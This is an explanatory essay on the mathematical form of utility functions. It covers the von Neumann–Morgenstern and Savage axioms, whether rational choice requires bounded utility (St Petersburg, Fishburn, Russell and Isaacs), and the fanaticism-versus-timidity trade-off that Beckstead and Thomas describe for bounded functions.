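# What form should a utility function take? Boundedness, time discounting and aggregation

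## What is a utility function, and what does its definition leave open?

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome of a choice. Someone who does not know which outcome an option will lead to can then rank the options by the average number assigned to each option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use such functions to model consumers, investors and governments. Philosophers use them to study what makes choices consistent and what makes one state of the world better than another.

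In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its standard form and proved a theorem about when suitable numbers exist. The theorem does not settle whether the numbers have an upper and a lower limit, whether later welfare counts for less, or how the welfare of many individuals combines into one figure.

### Outcomes, prospects and expected utility

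An outcome is one way things could turn out, complete in every respect that matters to the choice. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability; many writers call it a lottery or a gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. She would most like to be dry with nothing to carry (utility 10), then dry with an umbrella (5), then wet (0). If she takes the umbrella, she gets 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it, her expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

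If the three numbers are changed to 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella now yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. The order of the outcomes is therefore not enough to determine the advice, and the gaps between the numbers have to mean something too. It is not obvious where that meaning could come from if we can only find out which of two things the walker prefers.

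### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

We can measure how far apart outcomes are in utility by asking about preferences between gambles as well as between outcomes, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary the probability until she is indifferent. Suppose that happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 3/4, so Bangkok must also have utility 3/4. If she had been indifferent at 1/10 instead, Bangkok's utility would be 1/10, only slightly higher than Amsterdam's.

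This works only if her preferences hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated four conditions, or axioms, here in a modern wording, where A, B and C are any prospects:

- Completeness: she prefers A to B, or B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then for some probability p she is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
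- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when, for every C and every p above zero, "A with probability p, otherwise C" is at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C".

The theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all the prospects one can build from them. Preferences over these prospects satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that one prospect is preferable to another exactly when its expected u is higher. These numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. (Leonard Savage later gave axioms from which the probabilities follow as well.)

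The holidays also show why the theorem is true. Consider a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. By independence, the traveller does not mind if we replace Bangkok with the gamble she likes equally, a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The coin toss then gives a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Its expected utility is the same number, 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8. The same kind of replacement reduces any prospect to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The prospect's expected utility equals that chance, and she prefers a larger chance to a smaller one, so she prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

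People have disputed all four axioms. Completeness demands that everyone be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it is doubtful that anyone must be able to do so. The money pump is a well-known defence of transitivity. Someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back, which leaves her with what she started with and less money. Many people say they would accept no risk of death, however small, for $10, which would violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

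The most famous counterexample is to independence, and the French economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953. In one version there are a hundred tickets. One gamble pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people choose the certain $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing in both gambles, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires the reverse. Decision theorists still disagree about whether these people are irrational or the axiom is too strong.

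### Zero and unit

The traveller's utilities were 0, 3/4 and 1. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would represent the same preferences, since 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same kind of change, because it multiplies the temperature by 9/5 and adds 32.

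For a single chooser, the choice of zero and unit is harmless because it doesn't affect how she ranks her prospects. But it can matter when different people's numbers are added together. Suppose that Ann and Ben both rank the three cities as the traveller did, with indifference at 3/4. If both have scales from 0 to 1, sending Ann to Cardiff and Ben to Bangkok gives a total of 1.75, and so does the reverse. If Ann's scale instead runs from 0 to 10, which represents her preferences equally well, the totals become 10.75 and 8.5 respectively. Cardiff may be wonderful for Ann and only the least bad option for Ben, or the other way round, and their preferences over holidays and gambles would be the same in either case. The choice of zero matters only when the options differ in how many people exist. Adding 3 to everybody's number raises all totals equally if the population is the same size, but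 otherwise raises the total more for the larger population.

None of these changes affects whether the function has limits. If utility never rises above some finite number, four times utility plus one also has a finite upper limit. The preferences therefore determine whether a limit exists, although its value is a matter of convention.

### Representing preferences and measuring goodness

The word "utility" has had several meanings. Broome (1991), in *Utility*, starts from its ordinary English sense, usefulness, and from Jeremy Bentham's special sense, the tendency of a thing to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. Economists later used the word in two more ways. In a "social welfare function", a formula that ranks states of society by how well each person fares, a person's utility is her wellbeing. In the theory of choice, her utility is the value of whatever function represents her preferences.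 *Lessons from economics* attributes some persistent mistakes to mixing these meanings.

A person's utility can differ from her welfare. A parent may prefer to die so that a child can live, and a function that represents the parent's preferences will then give the higher number to the outcome in which the parent fares worse. Utility and welfare can also differ for someone who cares only about her own welfare. Suppose that welfare has its own scale, and that she is indifferent between a life at level 50 and a coin toss between lives at 0 and 120. If u(0) = 0 and u(120) = 1, then u(50) = 1/2, although 50 is less than half of 120. She violates none of the axioms, but her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility reflects her caution about welfare as well as her welfare itself.

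So a "correct" utility function could be one that ranks prospects as a given agent does, in which case the agent's own preferences are the only standard. Or it could be one that measures how good outcomes are, in which case an agent with perfectly consistent preferences may still have the wrong function. The mathematics allows either, because we can read the four axioms as conditions on what somebody prefers or on what is better. Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, points out that expected utility theory does not by itself make utility a measure of how much good a person has. That takes a further claim, which he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that the best prospect is the one with the greatest expected good, and the cautious woman's preferences do not fit this hypothesis.

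From here on, "welfare" means how well a life or a moment goes for the individual who lives it, and "utility" on its own means von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. A social utility function is a utility function for ranking options on behalf of a group.

### Bounded, unbounded and infinite

Utility is bounded if it always stays between two fixed finite numbers. It need not reach them. For example, if welfare x can take any value from zero upwards, x/(x + 1) keeps rising but never reaches 1. Utility is unbounded if every outcome has a finite utility but no such pair of numbers exists. A function can grow slowly and still be unbounded. The logarithm of wealth is an example, because it rises by the same amount each time wealth doubles, and we can always imagine wealth doubling again.

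An outcome of infinite utility is a different matter, because its utility alone exceeds any finite number. The usual example is Blaise Pascal's wager, in which eternal life with God outweighs every earthly stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that such an outcome violates continuity. For example, no gamble between a mediocre life and heaven is exactly as good as a good life. Any positive chance of heaven, however small, gives the gamble infinite expected utility and makes it better than the good life. With no chance of heaven, only the mediocre life remains, which is worse.

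If utility is unbounded, a prospect can have infinite expected utility even though each of its outcomes has finite utility. In the St Petersburg gamble, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in a 1713 letter with money as the prize, the prize is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expectation, so the expectation is infinite. If the prizes are money, one can reply that extra money matters less and less to the winner, but that reply is unavailable if the prizes are amounts of utility.

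The theorem above doesn't settle whether utility should be bounded, because it covers only finitely many outcomes, and any finite list of numbers has a largest and a smallest member. The question arises only with infinitely many outcomes, where the answer depends on technical choices. *Lipschitz Bernoulli Utility Functions* (Ok and Weaver, 2021) observes that the most common version of the theorem, in which the agent ranks every probability distribution over the outcomes and a matching continuity condition holds, yields only bounded functions. The paper also proves a version with fewer distributions and a different continuity condition, in which utility may be unbounded.

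### One formula, three open questions

Most of the disagreements about form fit into a single expression. Write wᵢ(t) for the welfare of individual i at time t, and D(t) for the weight that welfare at time t receives. The value of an option is then

V = E[ f( Σᵢ Σₜ D(t) · wᵢ(t) ) ]

where E stands for the expectation, the probability-weighted average. For each way things could turn out, one multiplies everybody's welfare at every time by the weight for that time and adds up the results. One then applies f to the total, and averages over the possibilities. The total says how much weighted welfare an outcome contains, and f converts that amount into utility. If f is a straight line, the formula amounts to Bernoulli's hypothesis for a whole society, with the weighted total as the measure of good.

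A small example shows what each part of the formula does. Ann and Ben live through two periods, and in the baseline each has welfare 5 in each period, 20 in all. The table lists three alternatives, each with a total or expected total of 22. If f(x) = x and D(t) = 1, all three are better than the baseline. For each alternative, changing one part of the formula is enough to make it worse than the baseline.

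| Alternative | Welfare | Change to the formula | Baseline | Alternative after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Total of 44 on heads, 0 on tails | f(x) = x/(x + 20), which is bounded | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Delay | Each has 2 now and 9 later | D = 1/2 for the later period | 15 | 13 |
| Unequal split | Ann has 11 in each period, Ben has 0 | Add the square roots of welfare | 8.9 | 6.6 |

The choice of f determines whether utility is bounded and, more broadly, how much risk to the total is worth taking for the chance of a larger one.

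D(t) is the weight given to welfare at time t. If D(t) = 1 at all times, a given amount of welfare counts the same whenever it comes. Pure time preference means letting D fall merely because the welfare comes later, and its yearly rate is δ. If that rate is constant, D(t) = 1/(1 + δ)ᵗ, which is exponential discounting, but D could also fall quickly at first and slowly afterwards.

The sum leaves several questions open. Adding Ann's welfare to Ben's requires a common unit, which their preferences over gambles do not provide. The sum also treats Ann's gain as cancelling Ben's equal loss, however unequal they already are. Critics would use another rule, but the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum from axioms about individual and social preference. The total also depends on who is counted, because an extra person with positive welfare raises it. Finally, the sum may have infinitely many terms.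 One unit of welfare in every period for ever has no finite total if D(t) = 1, but if the weight halves each period, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

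## Do the axioms of rational choice require utility to be bounded?

In the St Petersburg gamble for money, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize starts at $2 and doubles with every tails. The expected payment is infinite, although three players in four will win $4 or less. Nobody would pay a fortune to play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the earliest attempts to explain why changed the assumption about how much the prizes are worth to the player.

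In 1728 the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested that a sensible person has no more use for 20 million coins than for 10 million. Suppose that extra money stops mattering at 2²⁴ dollars, about $17 million. Each of the first 24 tosses adds $1 to the expectation, and all later tosses together add another $1, so the gamble is worth $25. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed instead that the utility of wealth is its logarithm. For someone who owns nothing else, the expected utility is then ½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + … = 2 ln 2 = ln 4, so the gamble is worth exactly $4 to them.

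Unlike Cramér's function, Bernoulli's is unbounded, and the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that an unbounded function still allows infinite expected utility. If utility is the logarithm of money, we can offer e² dollars for heads on the first toss, e⁴ on the second, e⁸ on the third, e¹⁶ on the fourth and so on. The first four prizes are roughly $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million. Their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the expected utility of the game is infinite. The same method works for any utility function without an upper limit, because for every n some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ.

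If utility is unbounded and we can attach any prize to any toss, some prospects therefore have infinite expected utility. Whether this contradicts the axioms of rational choice depends on which prospects the axioms cover.

### Finitely many outcomes

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to prospects with finitely many outcomes, allow unbounded utility. For example, someone who ranks all such prospects by the expected number of years she will live satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and her utility has no upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the axioms entail a bound. It argues that a prize of infinite utility would violate continuity, because no gamble between $1 and that prize would be exactly as good as $2. But this argument excludes only prizes of infinite utility, and every lifespan in the example has finite utility.

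A problem arises when she also has to rank prospects with infinitely many outcomes. Let the St Petersburg prizes be years of life, and compare the gamble with 100 years for certain. Continuity requires some probability p at which she is indifferent between the 100 years and a p chance of the gamble, with nothing otherwise. A shortened gamble that pays nothing if the first n tosses are all tails has an expectation of n years, so a p chance of it is worth pn years, which is more than 100 once n is greater than 100/p. The full gamble is better still, so she prefers any positive chance of it to the 100 years. If p = 0, she gets nothing and prefers the 100 years, so no value of p makes her indifferent. At least one assumption must therefore be dropped, and in the versions of the theorem that cover every probability distribution, it is usually unbounded utility, as Ok and Weaver observed.

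### Savage's axioms

Leonard Savage's 1954 system starts from states of the world and outcomes, and defines an act as any assignment of an outcome to every state. Savage assumed that the agent can rank all acts, including those that correspond to no real option. From seven postulates, P1 to P7, he derived a utility for each outcome and a probability for each event, rather than taking the probabilities as given.

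The first six postulates are enough to show that the agent maximises expected utility among acts with finitely many outcomes. P7 extends this result to all other acts. Under P7, if one act is at least as good as every outcome another might yield, it is at least as good as the other act, and if it is no better than any of those outcomes, it is no better than the other act. The same holds when we compare the acts given that some event occurs. For example, someone who prefers a week in Bangkok to every prize in a raffle should prefer the week in Bangkok to a raffle ticket.

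Savage did not realise that these postulates limit utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn discovered it later. Fishburn published the result in 1970, and Savage added a footnote to his second edition in 1972. In outline, one supposes that utility has no upper limit and derives a contradiction:

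1. Savage's postulates guarantee a series of separate events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Because every assignment of outcomes to states is an act, there is an act S that yields a utility of at least 2 in the first event, at least 4 in the second, at least 8 in the third, and so on.
2. S is better than any outcome. Take an outcome with utility 100. Let T be the act that matches S in the first 101 events and yields a baseline outcome of utility 0 in all the others. T has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of at least 101, so it is better than the outcome. S and T differ only in the later events, where everything S might yield is better than the baseline, so by P7 S is at least as good as T.
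3. Now replace the outcome of S in the first event with a better one, and call the new act S+. The two acts differ only in that event, and S+ is better there, so S+ is better than S.
4. Yet S is better than every outcome, and so better than everything that S+ might yield. By P7, S is at least as good as S+, which contradicts step 3.

The same argument with good and bad swapped gives a lower limit. The probabilities don't have to halve each time. Cassese (2023) notes in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* that the bound follows whenever there are infinitely many disjoint events with positive probability and every assignment of outcomes is an act. If utility had no upper limit, we could assign each event of probability p a prize with utility at least 1/p, so each event would add at least 1 to the expected utility.

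In 1971 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a boundedness theorem for a similar system, with a continuity axiom in place of P7. Suppose one act is better than another, and take a series of ever smaller events that shrinks to nothing. Under Arrow's axiom, monotone continuity, the first act remains better if we replace its outcomes with some fixed outcome in an event far enough along the series. So if S+ is better than S, it must still be better when it yields only the baseline after some large number of tosses. But then it has finitely many outcomes and a finite expected utility, and S is better than any act of that kind. Arrow welcomed the result because he thought a rational agent's utility had to be bounded to avoid the St Petersburg paradox.

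### Two tickets for the same gamble

Someone who favours unbounded utility might blame the contradiction on P7 or the unlimited supply of acts, since both are rather technical assumptions. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) derive a similar contradiction from an idea that most decision theorists already accept in a weaker form. They imagine Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and maximises expected money whenever there are finitely many possible amounts. She also prefers one prospect to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

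Nothing Lin could have for certain is exactly as good as a St Petersburg ticket. She prefers the ticket to any finite sum, because it is better than each of the shortened gambles, which are worth $1, $2, $3 and so on without end. But she would not exchange something worth more than every finite sum for the ticket, because the ticket is certain to pay a finite sum. Giving the ticket an infinite or otherwise exotic utility doesn't help, since an outcome with that utility would again have to be better or worse than the ticket.

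Now suppose there are two tickets, A and B, whose prizes depend on separate coins. Suppose we learn that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so B pays $16. Then A is better than B, because A is better than $16. If B's first heads came on the tenth toss, B pays $1,024, and A is still better. The same is true for every toss on which B's first heads could come, so A is better whatever we might learn about B.

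A contradiction now follows from what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It applies when the possibilities are divided into a finite or endless list of separate cases, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given each case, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better given some case, it is better overall. Savage's own sure-thing principle amounts to the same rule for finitely many cases. The countable principle makes A better than B when applied to the cases for B's coin, but makes B better than A when applied to the cases for A's coin, and these cannot both be true.

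Lin can avoid this result by rejecting the principle, but she will then make choices that are sure to leave her worse off. Suppose she owns ticket A, and a stranger in Long Beach offers her ticket B and $100 for it. The journey costs $50. She has no reason to prefer either ticket, so the trip looks like a gain of $50. When she arrives, she learns that B pays $16. She would now rather keep A than have $116, so she goes home with A, having lost $50. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, so she was certain to do better by staying at home.

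If Lin foresees her change of mind, she can stay at home, but Russell and Isaacs give a variant in which the stranger comes to her, tells her what A pays, and offers her B in exchange for A and $100. She knows she would accept, because she would prefer an unresolved ticket to whatever A pays. That would leave her with B less $100, which she now considers worse than A less $50. So she pays $50 to prevent the visit, although she could have let the stranger come and kept both A and the $50. She is paying to avoid information, and she would also refuse advice from a friend who shared all her aims and beliefs but knew more.

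The countable principle does not by itself require a bounded utility function. Suppose that Maggie can go to an aquarium, go to a park or stay at home. She always prefers the larger chance of the aquarium, however small the difference, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy the countable principle, but they violate continuity, because no chance of the aquarium is exactly as good as the park, and no real-valued utility function represents them. The principle excludes an endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from a fixed baseline. Russell and Isaacs show that, given the principle, each outcome's value has to be a list of numbers between −1 and 1, possibly an endless one, with expectations compared in the way a dictionary orders words. If continuity also holds, one number is enough, and utility is bounded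 in the ordinary sense.

### An endless series of bets

The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that unbounded utility exposes people to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. In the example below, the bets again depend on the toss on which a coin first lands heads, and the amounts are in units of utility.

| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
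| 1 | 1 if heads first comes on toss 1 | 3 if on toss 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 if on toss 2 | 9 if on toss 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if on toss 3 | 21 if on toss 4 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 22 if on toss 4 | 45 if on toss 5 | 1/32 |

In each new bet, the loss is 1 more than the previous bet's win, and the win is twice the loss plus 1. Someone who maximises expected utility accepts each bet. If she accepts them all and heads first comes on the third toss, she wins 9 and loses 10. If it comes on the fourth, she wins 21 and loses 22. She ends up 1 worse off unless the coin never lands heads, which has probability zero. With bounded utility the prizes cannot keep growing, so the series has to stop, and anyone who takes the last bet still has a chance of winning it.

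The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne replied to McGee in 2004 that when infinitely many strategies are available, each may be sure to turn out worse than some other, and it is hard to blame anyone for choosing such a strategy. This seems right when, for example, a person is invited to name any number and receive that many dollars, since a larger number would always have been better. But in the series above, refusing every bet is an option, and no other strategy is sure to do better. Lin makes only two choices, and no other strategy is sure to do better than staying at home.

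### A prospect that is better than itself

The conflict does not depend on a utility function, or on complete or transitive preferences. Take a baseline outcome Z and an endless series of outcomes G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that an even chance of G₂ or Z is better than G₁ for certain, an even chance of G₃ or Z is better than G₂, and so on. An even chance of G₁ or Z is also better than Z.

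Now consider a prospect that yields Z with probability 1/2, G₁ with probability 1/4, G₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. If we replace Z with an even chance of G₁ or Z, replace G₁ with an even chance of G₂ or Z, and continue along the series, every replacement is an improvement, so the new prospect should be better than the old one. But the new probability of G₁ is half of 1/2, or 1/4, the new probability of G₂ is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on, which leaves 1/2 for Z. The new prospect is therefore identical to the old one, so it should be better than itself, which is impossible.

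This proof compares two endless lists of prospects item by item. If there are arbitrarily bad outcomes as well as arbitrarily good ones, a much weaker rule is enough for a contradiction. The rule is that a random choice among prospects that are all worse than some outcome is itself worse than that outcome, and likewise for better. Suppose that a gamble yields utilities of 3, −9, 27, −81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The contributions to its expected utility are

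1.5 − 2.25 + 3.375 − 5.0625 + …

If we group the possibilities in pairs, starting with the first, every pair has a negative total. The gamble is then a random choice among prospects that are all worse than utility 0, so it is worse than 0. But if we set the first possibility aside and pair up the rest, the first possibility and every pair are positive, so the gamble is better than 0.

We could try replacing this rule with one about indifference, which says that if every prospect in a random choice is exactly as good as some outcome, so is the random choice. Suppose a gamble has utilities of 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which contribute 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. If we pair the possibilities from the beginning, every pair is exactly as good as 0, so the gamble is too. But if we set the first possibility apart and pair the others, the others together are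 exactly as good as 0 and the first is better, so the gamble should be better than 0. This version also needs transitivity and the assumption that an even chance of a better and a worse prospect lies between them in value.

### Restricting the acts

All these arguments assume that the agent ranks a prospect like the St Petersburg gamble. Wakker drops this assumption. He thinks the main fault in Savage's system is the requirement that the agent completely rank all acts, and he knows of no sensible complete ranking of acts whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. He keeps Savage's other postulates, adapting some of them, and requires the agent to rank only the acts with finitely many outcomes and any others that meet some extra conditions.

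One condition is that each act be exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes. The other, truncation-continuity, is that if an act is better than some act with finitely many outcomes, it must remain at least as good as that act when we lower every outcome above a high enough level to that level. A matching condition applies when we raise the worst outcomes. Wakker proves that an agent who satisfies his conditions maximises expected utility, that all the expected utilities are finite, and that the utility function may still be unbounded. She can rank a gamble that pays utility n if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. Its prizes have no upper limit, but its expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2. She can also rank prospects whose utilities follow a normal distribution, which has no highest or lowest value.

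This reply blocks step 1 of Fishburn's proof because S is no longer an act, but the theory then cannot guide choices involving S. Cassese restricts the acts even further, not requiring every act with finitely many outcomes to be available, and also obtains unbounded utility. In his theorem, however, the value of an act is its expected utility plus a term he calls a bubble, which is zero for every act whose possible utilities are bounded. Two acts with the same expected utility can therefore differ in value because of their most extreme outcomes.

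The St Petersburg gamble is easier to exclude from a list of acts than from an agent's beliefs. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the gamble because no bank could cover every prize, so anyone who offers it is lying. But Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, observe that the problem remains if the agent gives the offer any positive probability of being honest, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of a gamble with infinite expected utility has infinite expected utility. An agent with unbounded utility who wants all her options to have finite expected utility must therefore give such offers zero probability or believe that enormous prizes become unlikely faster than they become valuable. Her utility function and her beliefs are then no longer independent, whereas Savage's system allows any probabilities to be combined with any bounded utilities.

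A stricter version of the same reply would allow only prospects with finitely many outcomes, but this restriction is hard to maintain. Suppose a child may later face any of infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. Her parents' choice of school affects which of those decisions she will face, so their choice already has infinitely many possible outcomes.

We can also revise Savage's axioms to start with acts that have finitely many outcomes and add others only as limits of these. All preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms satisfy the revised ones, and so do some with unbounded utility. The revised axioms still cover the St Petersburg gamble, which has infinite utility, but exclude the gambles with alternating gains and losses because their shortened versions approach no limit. This revision blocks Fishburn's step 3 instead of step 1. S and S+ both have infinite utility,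 so neither is better, although S+ is sure to turn out at least as well and has an even chance of turning out better. The agent gives up the sure-thing principle for such acts, so she no longer has any reason to accept a free improvement to a gamble she already holds. Finer rules can rank many gambles of this kind, but these rules no longer follow from comparing expected utilities.

### Finite rules and infinite cases

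The remaining reply is to keep both unbounded utility and the St Petersburg gamble, but deny that a rule that is sound for finitely many cases must also hold for infinitely many. In arithmetic, we can group the terms of a finite sum however we like without changing the total, but 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … seems to equal 0 or 1 depending on where the brackets go. We don't conclude from this that numbers must be bounded. On this view, the two-ticket argument makes a similar mistake, because it relies on getting the same verdict whether we sort the same possibilities by B's coin or by A's.

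Russell and Isaacs answer that the argument for the sure-thing principle never depended on the number of cases. The main reasons for accepting it are that people who violate it choose strategies that are sure to turn out worse than an available alternative, pay to avoid information, and ignore better-informed advisers. Lin does all three. It is also ordinary to learn the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers. Someone who looks out of the window, for example, does not begin with a finite list of everything she might see.

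Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne also offered a defence that would cover Lin. Her earlier and later selves are like two players in a game, who may each act rationally even though their combined choices turn out badly. But the defence applies equally to finitely many cases, so if it excuses Lin, it also excuses people with Allais's preferences, who violate the finite sure-thing principle and can end up with a strategy that was sure to turn out worse. To accept the finite rule and reject the countable one, we would need a reason for the finite rule that doesn't depend on such losses. Some arguments for the finite rule are of this kind, including those about how an agent fares in the long run, and Russell and Isaacs concede that these don't extend so easily to infinitely many cases.

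They do not claim to have settled the matter. It seems perfectly reasonable to them to give up a sure dollar for any chance, however small, of a longer life, provided that life is long enough. But if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, those preferences are enough to construct a St Petersburg gamble, which raises all of Lin's difficulties.

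## What does a bounded utility function get wrong?

Someone with a bounded utility function can satisfy every axiom in the last section, including the countable sure-thing principle, so the case against such functions has to rest on the choices they lead to. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, her ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is below 1 in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

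Each trade seems well worth making, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first.

### Timid, fanatical or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to rank prospects has at least one of these properties:

- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness: for any finite good x and any positive probability p, however small, a p chance of some finite good y is better than x for certain.
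- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" fall in probability, there is some good and some slight fall in its probability that no increase in the good can make up for.
- Non-transitivity: "better than" is not transitive.

To see why, suppose that a theory is not timid, so that on some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the good always makes up for a slight fall in probability. Starting from x for certain, we can lower the probability slightly and raise the good enough to make the prospect better. A finite number of such steps brings the probability down to any positive p. (The probability cannot get stuck above a limit such as 1/2, because a slight fall from just above 1/2 can reach it and another can go below it.) If "better than" is transitive, the final prospect is better than x for certain, so the theory is fanatical.

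Expected utility theory is transitive, so whether utility is bounded determines which of the other two applies. Let getting nothing have utility 0. If utility has no upper limit, then for any outcome x and any probability p above 0, some outcome y has a utility greater than u(x)/p. A p chance of y, and otherwise nothing, is then better than x for certain. If utility has an upper limit, some x has a utility above 99.9 per cent of that limit. Getting x for certain is then better than a 99.9 per cent chance of any outcome, however good, and otherwise nothing.

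For example, let u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/100), where x is years of happy life. Utility rises towards 1 without reaching it. A sure 1,000 years has utility 0.99995, and a 99.9 per cent chance of a billion years has an expected utility of 0.999, so someone with this function turns down the billion years. With the devil, she makes three trades and then stops:

| Trades made | Years | Probability | Expected utility |
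|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.99696 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.99601 |

The fourth trade offers 9,000 more years, but these can add at most 0.00005 to her utility, while the lower probability reduces her expected utility by about 0.001.

### Where to put the limit

The value of the limit is a matter of convention, but how close a given life comes to it does affect choices. With the function above, 100 years gets 63 per cent of the way and 1,000 years almost all of it. Other bounded functions give different advice:

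| Utility of x years | Sure 1,000 years | 99.9% chance of a billion | Trades with the devil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−x/100) | 0.99995 | 0.999 | 3 |
| 1 − exp(−x/10,000) | 0.095 | 0.999 | 5 |
| x/(x + 100) | 0.909 | 0.999 | 5 |

The functions in the top and bottom rows have the same limit and start to rise at the same rate. They differ only in how fast they approach the limit, but this difference reverses the choice between 1,000 years and the billion.

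The axioms do not favour any of these rows. If the function only has to represent one person's preferences, this is no objection, because her choices between gambles determine the row. But if the function is meant to measure how good outcomes are, there ought to be a reason why extra years start to lose value after one century rather than a hundred centuries. Barrett (2024) doubts in *In Defence of Moderation* that there is such a reason for moral value. He argues that if happy lives are valuable, each additional one must be as valuable as the last, and that it is even harder to deny that each additional life of suffering is as bad as the last.

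The usual reply is that lives may always add the same value even though their utility levels off. The limit then expresses an attitude to risk, like the cautious woman's in the first section. Barrett leaves open whether this removes the arbitrariness or only shifts it elsewhere. Either way, the attitude is odd. With 100 years guaranteed, someone with the first function would accept a risk of immediate death of nearly 37 per cent for a long enough life. With 1,000 years guaranteed, she would accept a risk of at most 1 in 22,000, and with 5,000 years, at most 1 in 5 × 10²¹.

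### Bad advice at ordinary probabilities

A limit on utility also affects choices that involve no small probabilities. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, two options each depend on the toss of a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

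They also describe a rescue with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we can change it so that, if it goes ahead, it saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and partly fails the rest of the time, saving 999. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each change like this looks like a clear improvement. After a thousand of them, a partial failure saves nobody, and the rescue has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an astronomical number of people. A timid theory implies that, in some case like this, the final rescue is no better than the original. If we apply 1 − exp(−n/100) to the number of lives saved, the first change is an improvement but the second is not, because losing a 0.1 per cent chance of saving one more life outweighs gaining a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 90,000 more. A function that levels off more slowly has the same problem at larger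 numbers.

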